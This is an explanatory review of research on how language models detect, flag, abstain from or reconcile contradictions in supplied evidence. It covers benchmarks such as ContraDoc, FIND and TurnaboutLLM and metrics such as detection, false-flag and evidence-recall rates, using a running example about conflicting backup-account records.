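# How language models handle contradictions in the evidence they are given

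## What counts as a contradiction in evidence, and what a model can do about it

Large language models are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. People use them to summarize search results, work out a tax bill from a client's file, or reconstruct what happened on a computer network. The documents, records or statements that people give a model to draw conclusions from are its supplied evidence. Sometimes the items in it cannot all be true. Researchers have tested whether models find such conflicts, mention them, and become less confident as a result.

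In a constructed example, an investigator wants to know whether someone stole a customer database, and gives a model two records. One is a maintenance note: "Account backup02 copied the customer database at 01:40. Planned work." The other is a log entry from the directory, the system that holds an organisation's user accounts: "03:15, account created: backup02." Neither record looks wrong alone, since backups run at night and administrators create accounts. Together, they imply that backup02 copied the database 95 minutes before the account existed.

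Both records reach the model as part of its context, the text available to it when it writes an answer. A user may paste them in. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks out passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the context. The model then has to deal with all of them together. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, point out that 20 retrieved documents make 190 pairs, too many for a working product to compare one pair at a time.

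Anyone who can write to one of those sources can put text in front of the model. A planted account is a false story, document or record that someone places among the evidence to mislead its readers. It contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that searches for hidden commands will miss it. Suppose an intruder created backup02 at 03:15, copied the data, and then wrote the maintenance note to make the theft look routine, but carelessly gave the time as 01:40. The conflict between the two times may be the only trace of the lie in the evidence.

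### Kinds of conflict

Two statements form a strict contradiction when they cannot both be true under any reading of the case. The backup02 records are instead a defeasible conflict, in which the statements seem to clash but can both be true if some further fact holds. The two machines' clocks may disagree, or an administrator may have deleted an older backup02 and made a new one. If a third record stated that the clocks agreed to the second and that no account of that name existed before 03:15, the note and the log could no longer both be true.

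Gokul and colleagues call this arrangement a conditional contradiction. Their example is a family that always takes its winter holiday in the tropics, goes skiing every winter, and has a strict rule of one holiday a year, in winter. Such cases are hard to write. Two annotators checked 40 that Claude 3 Sonnet had generated and found a conflict in only 17. The researchers attribute this to the subtlety of the contradictions, which may be part of the reason. But one of their published examples combines two identical descriptions of a painter with a remark about his devotion to his work, and it is hard to see how the remark could make the descriptions conflict. A model that reports no contradiction in that example is still scored as having missed one.

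Many datasets define contradiction more loosely than the strict definition does. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) set aside the logical standard, that no possible world makes both sentences true, as too narrow to be useful. They instead count two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" qualify, although each may have sold the other a boat. The backup02 pair would probably qualify too. A benchmark built on this standard mixes strict contradictions with defeasible conflicts, and a model that answers "not necessarily" to the boat pair is marked wrong even though its answer is correct under the strict definition.

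Two further rules in that paper matter for evidence. The sentences must concern the same event, so two accounts that share the name backup02 but concern separate systems do not contradict each other. Conflicting reports also count as a contradiction, even though both reports exist. For example, eyewitnesses said that a man had jumped over the turnstile of a London underground station, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked in casually. Evidence nearly always consists of reports like these. The maintenance note and the log entry both exist, but their contents conflict.

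Human readers also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) used 275 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 annotators, for which "contradiction" was the most common label. No pair got that label from all 100 annotators, and on average 62% chose it. The researchers picked this set partly because its contradictions are contentious, so the average is weak evidence about plainer cases.

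Even when two records strictly contradict each other, proving one false doesn't always prove the other true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Conflicting records are usually contraries. For example, the account may have been created at 02:15 and the copy run at 04:00, in which case both the log and the note are wrong.

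The backup02 conflict is also implicit, meaning that it appears only after one or more steps of inference across the evidence. Neither record mentions the other. The reader has to infer that an account must exist before it can copy anything, and that an account created at 03:15 did not exist at 01:40. If the note had put the account's creation at 00:50, the conflict would have been explicit. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) classed 36% of the 253 real Wikipedia inconsistencies in *WikiContradict* as implicit. In one, the reader discovers the conflict over the number of Lusitania survivors only by subtracting 1,195 from 1,959. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, reserve the term for conflicts that take at least two inferential steps, so scores on "implicit" conflicts from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

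A memory conflict is different in kind. It is a clash between the supplied evidence and what the model learned in training. If the note dated the copy to 30 February, the model would need no second record to object, because the calendar it learned has no such day. (The knowledge that accounts must exist before they act also comes from training, but there it only links two records that clash with each other.)

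### Five responses

Suppose the investigator asks, "Was the 01:40 copy legitimate?" A model can respond in five ways, and can combine some of them.

| Response | Sample answer |
| --- | --- |
| Flagging | "The note has backup02 copying the database at 01:40, but the directory log puts the creation of that account at 03:15. Both cannot be right unless the clocks differ." |
| Abstention | "I cannot tell from these records whether the copy was legitimate." |
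| Hedging | "The copy was probably legitimate." |
| Silent resolution | "Yes. The copy was planned maintenance." |
| Reconciliation with an invented cause | "Yes. Administrators deleted backup02 after the copy and created it again at 03:15." |

Flagging means telling the user that pieces of evidence conflict, and ideally which ones. In an investigation it is almost always right, and it takes only a sentence or two. Elsewhere it can distract. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, sets out how a good answer should handle each type of disagreement among search results. If one page gives the Titanic's departure as "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and another as "April 1912", the answer should be plain and express no doubt. If sources hold opposing opinions, it should lay out the debate neutrally. If sources refer to different things and are compatible,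 it should merge them.

They also allow silent resolution, in which the model settles on one side of a conflict and answers without mentioning it. If search results give different totals for the countries that recognise same-sex marriage because some pages are older, the answer should use the newest total and may mention the older ones. If one page gives the wrong start date for a television season, the answer should disregard that page. Hou and colleagues mark more strictly. In one of their examples, one Wikipedia passage gives the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse as three, and another gives it as two. The answer "two monks" earns only partial credit, and so does an answer that gives both numbers but prefers one. The marking differs because the two Wikipedia passages have equal standing, so the reader has no reason to choose between them, whereas publication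 dates give a reason to prefer the newest total in the marriage example.

A planted account would fall under Cattan and colleagues' category of misinformation, for which they recommend relying on reliable sources. That advice works only if the model knows which source is false. It also comes from a setting where misinformation is rare. Annotators found it in 5 of 458 queries, which the researchers attribute to search engines demoting bad pages. A maintenance note written by an intruder goes through no such filter. Even if the model correctly sides with the log, dropping the note without mentioning it deprives an investigator of a clue to who wrote it.

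Whether a model recognises a conflict is a separate question from what it does about it. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately in tests of conflicting instructions, because the five small and mid-sized models tested often did not mention a conflict in their answers, even though they acknowledged it when asked.

Abstention, declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer, is reasonable when the answer depends on the disputed fact. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, built tax cases with such contradictions. In one, a married couple "file jointly" in one sentence and "file separately" in the next, and the tax owed depends on which is true. The prompt allowed the model to return an empty value if the facts did not determine the answer, but GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the same sum as for the version without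 the contradiction. Abstention would be wrong, though, if the investigator had asked which database backup02 copied, because the records do not disagree about that. If the model abstains without flagging the contradiction, the user has to find it alone.

Hedging lowers the stated confidence of an answer, which suits a conflict where the evidence still favours one side, such as when an automatic log conflicts with a note somebody typed from memory. But the investigator can't tell from the "probably" in the sample answer whether the records conflict or the model is just being cautious. Stating the answer without any hedge is worse. *ConflictScore* (2026) is a method for finding overconfident claims. It looks for claims that at least one supplied document supports and at least one contradicts.

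Reconciling two conflicting statements means explaining how both could be true, which is often what a sensible person does. Chan and colleagues give the example of "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", which are compatible if Cassie's job is to fetch coffee for her colleagues. They require a good explanation to be consistent with the first statement and, combined with it, to imply the second. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning mode on met both conditions for 63% of 195 pairs, as judged by another model. The models were told to reconcile the statements, so the figure measures how well they do it when asked, not how often they do it unasked.

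Neither condition requires the explanation to be true. The story of the deleted and re-created account meets both, though no record supports it. So does the suggestion that the directory's clock ran two hours ahead, which would move the account's creation to 01:15 on the note's clock, 25 minutes before the copy. Such an explanation is useful if the model presents it as a possibility the investigator can check, as in "If the clocks differ by more than 95 minutes, both records may be right; check the offset." If the model states it as fact, it adds an event to the file that nobody recorded. Making up an explanation can also make an inconsistency harder to detect afterwards, at least for people, as *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) found across five studies.

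### Measures

The detection rate is the share of contradictory inputs that a model flags as contradictory. It means little without the false-flag rate, the share of consistent inputs that the model wrongly flags, because a program that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%. Sadowski and Chudziak measure both rates for a checking step that they add to a tax calculator. The system withholds its figure when the check flags a contradiction, so a false flag can make it withhold a correct answer.

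A given false-flag rate does more harm when contradictions are rarer. In Gokul and colleagues' test, 1,167 of 1,867 document sets were labeled contradictory. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 57% of those when told to think step by step, and 95% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent sets. Contradictions are rarer in most material. De Marneffe and colleagues counted 72 among the 800 sentence pairs of one standard test set, or 9%. At that share, the same detection and false-flag rates would produce about 51 correct flags and 44 false ones in every 1,000 inputs, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

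A correct warning still has to point somewhere. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, argue that a bare "yes, there is an inconsistency" may confuse users, who cannot verify it. They use three measures for locating the conflicting passages:

- Evidence hit: 1 if the model's list contains every conflicting passage, otherwise 0.
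- Evidence recall: the share of the conflicting passages that the list contains.
- Evidence precision: the share of the list that consists of conflicting passages.

In the backup02 case, the conflicting passages are the note and the log entry. A model that names only the note gets a hit of 0, a recall of one half and a precision of 1. A model that names both records and eight irrelevant log lines gets a hit of 1 and a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.2. Over a whole test, the hit rate equals the detection rate multiplied by the hit rate among detected cases, so a model that detects 80% of contradictions and fully locates half of those has a hit rate of 40%.

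Abstention rates, like detection rates, need a control. Sadowski and Chudziak tested models on 91 tax cases with nothing wrong in them. GPT-5 mini answered all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 16.5%. An abstention rate on contradictory cases can therefore be interpreted only alongside the rate on the consistent originals.

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or numbers, as opposed to the probabilities it assigns to its output, which users do not normally see. Comparing two versions of one case shows whether a conflict affects stated confidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the copy was planned work when the directory log lists backup02 as created the previous evening. If it is still 90% sure when the log lists 03:15 instead, the conflict has not changed its stated confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the model is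 right, measured over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A model can meet that standard on a test made up mostly of ordinary questions and still be badly overconfident about conflicting records.

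## Finding a contradiction inside one document when asked to look

The easiest setting for a model is a single document and an instruction to find what is inconsistent in it. No other task competes for the answer, and every claim that matters is in the same text. A real case comes from Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), the AI company's web summary of its research paper of the same title. Before publishing, the researchers ran several models on late drafts of that paper. One passage put the test set at 375 problems. Another said that 83 of the 420 documents in the test set had lost part of their text. OpenAI's GPT-5 reported the mismatch, which takes five steps:

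1. Read both passages. If a document exceeds the limit on a model's input, the software cuts it, and a contradiction in the missing part is lost before the model starts. (This is what had happened to the 83 documents.)
2. Remember the first claim. The whole text stays in the model's context, but the model still has to draw on "375" when it processes a passage some pages later.
3. Meet the opposite claim, and recognise that a sentence about shortened documents also gives the size of the test set.
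4. Connect the two, which means seeing that both numbers describe the same set and that they differ.
5. Point to both passages, so that the authors can check.

If the model fails at any of the first four steps, the user sees the same result, a report that the document is consistent. In this case the conflict could be explained. The 420 included an extra set of documents that the sentence did not mention, so the number was correct and only the sentence needed fixing.

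### ContraDoc and the wording of the request

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) introduced the first human-checked collection of documents that contradict themselves. The scores it reports are for 2023 models and are now out of date, but researchers still use the documents.

Li and colleagues built the collection from news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories that they assumed were consistent. GPT-4 picked statements from each document and wrote a contradiction of each. It also wrote a reworded version, because it tended to change only a few words unless told otherwise. A program then either inserted the new sentence beside the old text or replaced the original statement with it. The replacements relied on the assumption that something else in the document would contradict the new sentence. Automatic filters removed edits that made the text read oddly. Two annotators then judged each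 edited document with the relevant sentences highlighted, and the researchers reviewed the disputed cases. The final collection has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 without any. The documents run from 100 to 2,200 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process.

Li and colleagues then gave four models three tasks. GPT-4's results depended heavily on which task it had:

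| What GPT-4 had to do | Result on the contradictory documents |
| --- | --- |
| Say yes or no: does the document contradict itself? | Detected 8% |
| Say yes or no, and after a yes quote the evidence | Detected 39%; detected and quoted the altered sentence in 35.6% |
| Accept that there is a contradiction, and list the five most suspicious sentences | Listed the altered sentence in 70.2% |

All three rows use the same model and documents. Asking for a quotation raised the detection rate nearly fivefold, even though GPT-4 had to give its verdict before quoting anything and so could not base the verdict on the quotation. The wording probably changed how readily GPT-4 said yes. In the yes-or-no task it almost never said yes, but it was right 97% of the time when it did. The 70.2% comes from an easier test, in which GPT-4 had five guesses and could not answer that there was no contradiction.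 Random guesses would have succeeded 16% of the time.

Meta's Llama 2 instead flagged nearly every document in the task with quotations, including 95% of the contradictory ones and about 98% of the consistent ones. It quoted the altered sentence for only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it detected. GPT-4 flagged between 5% and 6% of the consistent documents in the same task.

People did no better than GPT-4 in a test on 75 contradictory and 75 consistent documents, with one annotator per document. The annotators found and located the contradiction in 20 of the 75 contradictory documents (26.7%), and GPT-4 did so in 26 (34.7%), a difference too small to rank them. The annotators who had checked the collection had an easier job, because someone had already highlighted the two sentences in question for them.

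### FIND: long documents and errors that experts planted

ContraDoc used contradictions written by a model, in documents of a few pages at most. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIND, a benchmark of inconsistencies that financial experts helped to create. It has 500 documents, 375 for testing and 125 for development, each with one known inconsistency. The documents are reports by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that precede bond sales, companies' quarterly filings with the US securities regulator, documents on municipal bonds, and nonfiction books. The model has to quote the evidence and describe what is wrong with it. Another language model then decides whether the answer matches the planted error. Cohen's kappa between these automatic judges and a human judge was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement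 expected by chance.

GPT-5 did best, recovering 64% of the planted inconsistencies. The strongest models as a group recovered about 60%, and Kensho reports that scores fell on sources with longer or more complicated documents. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may find more.

The 64% is a detection rate. Experts separately judged how useful GPT-5's findings were, using 25 documents from each source. GPT-5 reported 2.6 findings per document on average, and the experts called 67% of them useful. That leaves slightly under one useless finding per document, so an auditor would lose little time if each takes a minute to dismiss. Kensho's summary also gives a "precision" of 53%, defined as the share of findings that exactly match the planted inconsistency. That definition can't be right across all the findings pooled together, because with one planted error and 2.6 findings per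 document, at most 38% could match. The researchers may have averaged document by document, or counted other genuine errors as well. The 67% is the safer figure to rely on.

Many of the useful findings were errors that nobody had planted. Lovering and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 50 research papers as posted and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions (69%) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* reports an average of about three inconsistencies per research paper and one per financial document, most of them minor.

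These finds also give reason to doubt the test results, because a document that a benchmark labels consistent may contain a contradiction its authors missed. A model that correctly flags the contradiction would then be scored as raising a false alarm. Li and colleagues' 442 "consistent" documents may include some like this.

Drafts of Kensho's own paper provide examples of the inconsistencies models find. The summary puts the number at five but lists six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught an implicit conflict between a total computing time of 6 hours for 420 documents, which works out to 0.86 minutes each, and a table that gave 2.1 minutes. GPT-5 caught a web address with one wrong letter. Gemini also caught a sentence that gave the best scores on one set of documents as 7 to 11 percent, while an appendix table showed none above 9 percent. On either version, the models missed about nine in ten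 of the errors in that set, so the 64 percent does not apply to every kind of document. Kensho's researchers then found an appendix table with its columns in the wrong order, which made it contradict the results in the main text. Several runs of several models had missed it.

### Why repeated runs disagree

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and usually picks each with some randomness, so two runs on the same document can differ in whether they find a contradiction. Suppose one run on Kensho's draft writes down both the 375 and the 420, and the next writes down only the 420. The first run can compare the two figures, but the second is likely to conclude that the draft is consistent because it never brought up the sentence with the 375.

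*Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (EMNLP 2025) presents a training method aimed at this cause. It trains the model to cover all the relevant passages in its written reasoning, which should make the verdict more accurate and more consistent from run to run.

Coverage deals with the second and third steps above, remembering a claim and encountering its opposite, but it can't guarantee the fourth. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 one sentence of a contradictory pair and asked it to find the other, it succeeded in 77.2% of cases and failed to connect the two in the rest.

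An easier approach is to run the model several times and combine the answers. Taking the most common answer, known as self-consistency, helps little if most runs overlook the same sentence. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues compared self-consistency with a single plain request and with asking the model to criticise its own answer, using GPT-4o and the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. None was clearly best at deciding whether a document is inconsistent. Collecting every inconsistency that any run reports would find more. If runs failed independently, two runs that each catch 64% of the inconsistencies would together catch 87%. But the misordered table casts doubt on that independence, and the useless findings would add up too.

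### Pointing to the right sentences

ContraDoc records only one conflicting sentence per document, the one the researchers altered, so a model that quotes it gets full credit without quoting the sentence it contradicts. With only one sentence to find, evidence hit and evidence recall are always equal. Tan and colleagues made a second collection from ContraDoc in which every inconsistent document has two sentences to find, so that the two measures can differ.

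They also proposed a procedure for finding more of the sentences, which they call redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document is inconsistent and, if so, which sentences are at fault.
2. If it says yes, delete those sentences and ask again about the shorter document.
3. Repeat until the model says no, and pool all the sentences it has named.
4. Show the model the pooled list and have it keep only the sentences that are truly inconsistent, and at least one.

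Each round leaves less text to search, so the hit rate and recall can only rise over the first three steps. Precision can fall as the list grows, and the last step is meant to shorten it. The procedure ranked at or near the top on all the evidence measures with both models and on both collections.

The method does not help when the model misses every contradiction in the first round, because a "no" ends the procedure. If two sentences contradict each other and the model names only one, deleting that sentence can also hide the other, which no longer has anything to contradict. The method suits a document with several separate errors better than one with a single contradiction.

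The scoring has a weakness of its own. Models often copy a sentence with small slips, so Tan and colleagues accept a quotation whose wording is at least 0.8 similar to the right sentence, on a scale that compares the words the two have in common. "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney", a pair from ContraDoc, have a similarity of 0.89 if every word counts equally. A model that quoted one could get credit for the other. (Their measure gives rarer words more weight, which would change the figure.)

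When two sentences in a document conflict, the earlier one seems harder to locate. Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, trained a small model to mark both conflicting claims in short passages. The overlap between its marks and the correct words was 0.755 for the claim that creates the conflict and 0.604 for the earlier claim, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the gap may arise because a language model wrote the conflicting claim into a finished text, and the style of such an edit may stand out.

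### Naming the kind of inconsistency

The July 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues at Hitachi America mainly tests how well models classify conflicts. The researchers gave models passages known to contain a conflict and asked which of 11 kinds it was, so the scores don't measure detection. In one passage, a company requires certification for all frontline staff and, two sentences later, makes it voluntary for staff who are not supervisors. The correct label is "normative and policy", which covers rules that cannot all apply. Other kinds include clashing quantities, dates, units and names. A company could use the labels to send each conflict to the right checker, such as an accountant for a wrong total or a lawyer for incompatible rules.

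OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly identified the kind of contradiction in 61.3% of 1,782 test passages, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. A much smaller model, with 300 million parameters, reached 61.9% after Kumar and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 labelled examples. The passages had a median length of 87 words, so limits on memory or attention do not explain GPT-5.4's errors.

Some of the errors probably arise because the categories overlap. The small model, given automatically marked evidence, labelled 20.4% of factual conflicts as temporal, and a false statement about when something happened could reasonably be either. Language models generated both the passages and the labels, and no human checked them. GPT-5.4 might score higher against labels that people had agreed on.

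Kumar and colleagues also tested how much it helps to mark the correct evidence. The small classifier's accuracy was 61.9% with no marks and 65.3% with the two conflicting claims marked. It fell to 51.5% when random stretches of text of the same length were marked instead, because the classifier had learned to rely on the marks. If this finding extends to larger systems, a first stage that points to the wrong sentences can do more harm than one that points to none.

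### What makes a contradiction hard to find

Results differ most clearly by kind of contradiction. These are GPT-4's hit rates for each kind in ContraDoc when it could list five sentences. A document can count under more than one kind.

| Kind | Example | Documents | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric | Donors are aged 20 to 45; one donor is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
| Negation | She donated a kidney; she never did | 87 | 85.1% |
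| Content | She gave it to a stranger; to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married; they are siblings | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual | A New York road is placed in California | 54 | 66.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor praises a project; he dislikes it | 101 | 61.4% |
| Causal | Someone slams a door, and it opens | 36 | 55.6% |
| Emotion | Rescuers search worriedly; they search happily | 86 | 50.0% |

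GPT-4 was good at finding contradictions between explicit statements of fact, but bad at finding those that required judging what a person would plausibly feel or what an action would cause. The rates for relation and causal conflicts are based on few documents. Li and colleagues suggest that training had given the models more practice at checking facts than at checking emotions. Many of the hard cases would not be strict contradictions, since a rescuer, for example, can be worried in the morning and happy by the evening. The mix of contradiction types also explains much of the difference between sources. GPT-4 found 82.0% of the contradictions in Wikipedia pages and 62.4% of those in stories, where 40% of documents had a clash of emotions.

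In ContraDoc, GPT-4 found contradictions more often when their two halves were further apart. It found 89.0% of those more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of closer ones, and 50.7% of those inside a single sentence. Li and colleagues had predicted the reverse and attributed the result to the uneven spread of types of contradiction across distances. The documents average only about 38 sentences, so the result can't settle what happens across a hundred pages. For people, at least, a conflict is much harder to spot when it crosses from one file to another. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), reviewers raised a concern that the files bore out in 9 of 23 judgements when the inconsistency lay inside one file, and in 5 of 78 when it showed only across files. Some of the files with an internal conflict repeated the mismatched account number, which probably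 made it easier to spot.

Document length made little difference within ContraDoc's range. GPT-4's hit rate was 64.0% on documents under 500 tokens, 74.1% on those between 1,000 and 1,500, and 68.1% on the longest, even though GPT-4's five guesses cover more of a short document than of a long one. The books in FIND's test set are much longer, averaging about 109,000 tokens, some fifty times the length of ContraDoc's longest document. Kensho saw scores fall on these books. The simplest cause is that some text was cut off, which affected at most 83 of the 420 documents, depending on the model.

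Factual contradictions, as Li and colleagues define them, require knowledge from outside the document, such as which state a road is in. GPT-4 scored 66.7% on them, barely below its overall 70.2%, so the need for everyday knowledge was not much of an obstacle even in 2023. The effect of needing specialist knowledge is harder to assess. In Kumar and colleagues' study, conflicts with a principle of the field were the easiest of the 11 kinds to name. A small classifier that received the correct evidence scored 0.793 on them, where 1 is perfect, against 0.454 on plain factual conflicts. But naming such a conflict in 87 words of text is very different from noticing it in a bond report. FIND's specialised documents are also long and complicated, so a low score on them could come from the specialised content, the length or the complexity.

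## Finding contradictions between separate documents and records

In a test such as FIND, the model gets one document and can read all of it. When the conflicting statements are in separate records, someone first has to decide which records to read together, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of records.

Ignoring order, 50 records form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. With one model request per check, checking every triple takes 392 times as many requests as checking each record alone.

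More comparisons also mean more false flags. Even a false-flag rate of 1% would produce about 12 false flags over 1,225 pairs. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in documents that set out how an AI assistant should behave. One method had a language model look for conflicts within groups of rules. It reported 221 conflicts, of which 3 held up. Another required the model to find a situation in which both rules apply and no behaviour satisfies both. It reported 13, of which 5 held up, and cost about a sixth more to run.

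Checking every pair of records can still miss a conflict. Suppose every administrator worked either the day shift or the night shift. One record puts Ana and Ben on different shifts, a second does the same for Ben and Carla, and a third for Carla and Ana. Any two of these records can be true together, but all three cannot, because two of the three people must have shared a shift. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves more generally that a set of statements can be inconsistent even though every pair in it is consistent. Checking every group of three can also miss conflicts. With four administrators and three shifts, it takes six such records to produce the conflict, and any five of them are compatible. Checking every group of six in a set of fifty records would mean checking about 15.9 million groups.

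A better approach is to reorganise the facts in the records so that related ones are side by side. One task in *LongHarness Bench* (2026) has 700 memos containing 2,500 statements, and exactly 15 of the memos conflict with the rest. In its example, one memo lists Ms. Lee as the Algebra 101 teacher, another schedules her for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. Checking every pair of memos would take 244,650 comparisons, but a model can instead read the memos once, build a table of people, courses and times, and check each claim against it. For the backup02 case, a table with one row per account, listing its creation time and everything it did, would put 03:15 and 01:40 on the same row.

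### Models as context validators

In April 2025, Gokul and colleagues tested whether a model could act as a "context validator", a check that runs after a search program has collected documents and before a model answers from them. They took sets of documents from HotpotQA, an existing question-answering dataset, and had Claude 3 Sonnet create contradictions of three types:

- **Inside a document (491 sets).** Claude picked a sentence, wrote its opposite and expanded the opposite into a paragraph, which went into the same document.
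- **Between a pair (356 sets).** The contradicting text went into the set as a separate document.
- **Conditional on a third (320 sets).** Claude wrote three documents on one topic, the third of which was meant to make the first two incompatible.

Another 700 sets had no planted contradiction. In the first of the three tasks, the four models, all from 2024, answered yes or no to whether the documents conflict. They did this once with a plain request and once with an instruction to think step by step. The table gives their detection rates for the first two types, averaged over two runs.

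| Model | Pair, plain | Pair, step by step | Inside one document, plain | Inside one document, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 83.1% | 21.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.7% | 64.0% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 48.8% | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 39.3% | 0.7% | 22.5% |

Every model found contradictions between two documents more often than contradictions inside one, whichever request it got. Detection rates for conditional contradictions generally fell in between, though some of those examples may not have contained a conflict. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one for internal consistency. The wording of the request may also have contributed, because models were asked whether "the documents" contain conflicting information, which could easily be read as a question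 about conflicts between them.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped three of the models but badly hurt the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, which became less likely to report a conflict. Over all three types, its detection rate fell from 53.5% to 19.8%, while the share of its flags that were correct rose from 91.6% to 98.7%. As with GPT-4 on ContraDoc, a small change in the request mostly changed how readily the model reported a conflict.

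The second task was to name the type of contradiction in a set known to contain one. Claude 3 Sonnet did best, with 40.1% correct. A program that always chose "within a single document" would have done slightly better, because 42% of the contradictory sets had that type.

In the third task, the model had to list the documents that conflict. Gokul and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of documents on both the model's list and the correct list by the number on at least one of the lists. A model that names only the maintenance note in the backup02 case would score 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73 when the request stated the type of contradiction and 0.55 when it did not. The best score when the type was not stated was 0.62, by Claude 3 Sonnet thinking step by step.

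Placing the conflicting documents far apart in the input did little harm to accuracy. With the plain request, Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 percentage points more accurate when the documents were far apart than when they were close, but with step-by-step reasoning the difference shrank to 0.7 points. Most models also did better when the contradicted sentence was central to its document, so they may do worse on the backup02 case, where the conflict depends on a time of day in a routine note.

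In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions within and between them. GPT-4o, judging pairs of passages, detected 88.2% of the contradictions between documents and 76.3% of those within a document. But its F1 score, which combines detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was lower between documents, at 46.9 against 75.3, because most of its flags there were wrong. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged 96 of 255 consistent pairs from separate documents (38%), against 10 of 62 from the same document (16%).

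Both studies found higher detection rates between documents, but in the legal study this came with more false flags. Some of these may arise when two passages cover different circumstances. In one example, a policy threatens legal action for any breach of an agreement, and another document lets a vendor disclose confidential information once the agreement has ended. The system flagged this pair, but the annotators saw no contradiction. The 38% probably overstates the rate of false flags on ordinary text, since most of the test pairs were included only because at least one detector had already flagged them.

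Mantravadi and colleagues reduced the errors by adding a small classifier trained to recognise contradictory sentences. When it disagreed with GPT-4o, the system used the answer with the higher confidence. Wrongly flagged contradictions between documents fell from 96 to 20, while missed contradictions rose from 6 to 12 out of 51. To save work, the system compares each sentence only with the five passages most similar to it in meaning, so it could miss a pair like the backup02 records, which share little wording apart from the account name.

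### Testimony against evidence

Detective games provide a harder test because their writers designed the contradictions as puzzles for people. *TURNABOUTLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 306 scenes from the *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa* series, in which the player exposes a false statement by presenting evidence that contradicts it. The model receives descriptions of the characters and the evidence, along with the witnesses' statements. It is told that a contradiction exists and must name one statement and one item of evidence that conflict. An average scene has about 6 statements and 21 items of evidence, which make roughly 120 pairs, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

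In one scene, the evidence puts the shots just after midnight on 25 December. A witness testifies that they rang out when a woman said "It's almost Christmas!" The contradiction takes several steps to reach:

1. Pick these two items out of all the possible pairs.
2. Infer from the evidence that Christmas Day had already begun when the shots were fired.
3. Infer from the woman's remark that Christmas Day had not yet begun when she spoke.
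4. Combine this with the testimony that the shots came as she spoke, which puts them before midnight.
5. Recognise that the shots cannot have come both before and after midnight.

The third step relies on general knowledge about how people talk. It also means the conflict may be only apparent, since the woman could have misread the clock. Yuan and colleagues' annotators deliberately ignored such possibilities and accepted any reasoning that follows ordinary rules about the world. A careful investigator would want the model to report the conflict and mention that she may have misread the clock.

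The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-R1, named a correct pair in 45.72% of scenes. To check whether the models remembered the games, Yuan and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only the names of the characters and evidence. Four models still averaged about 15%. The researchers attribute this to guesses based on the names and conclude that memorisation was minimal, but 15% is far above chance, and some of it could still come from memory.

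Longer context helped the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. The basic request averaged about 1,700 words, while the full request included the whole court case up to that point and averaged 44,000. The full request raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by about 15% but lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The gain is surprising because the basic request already included any story excerpt needed for the solution. Perhaps the rest of the story helped the larger models rule out wrong pairs.

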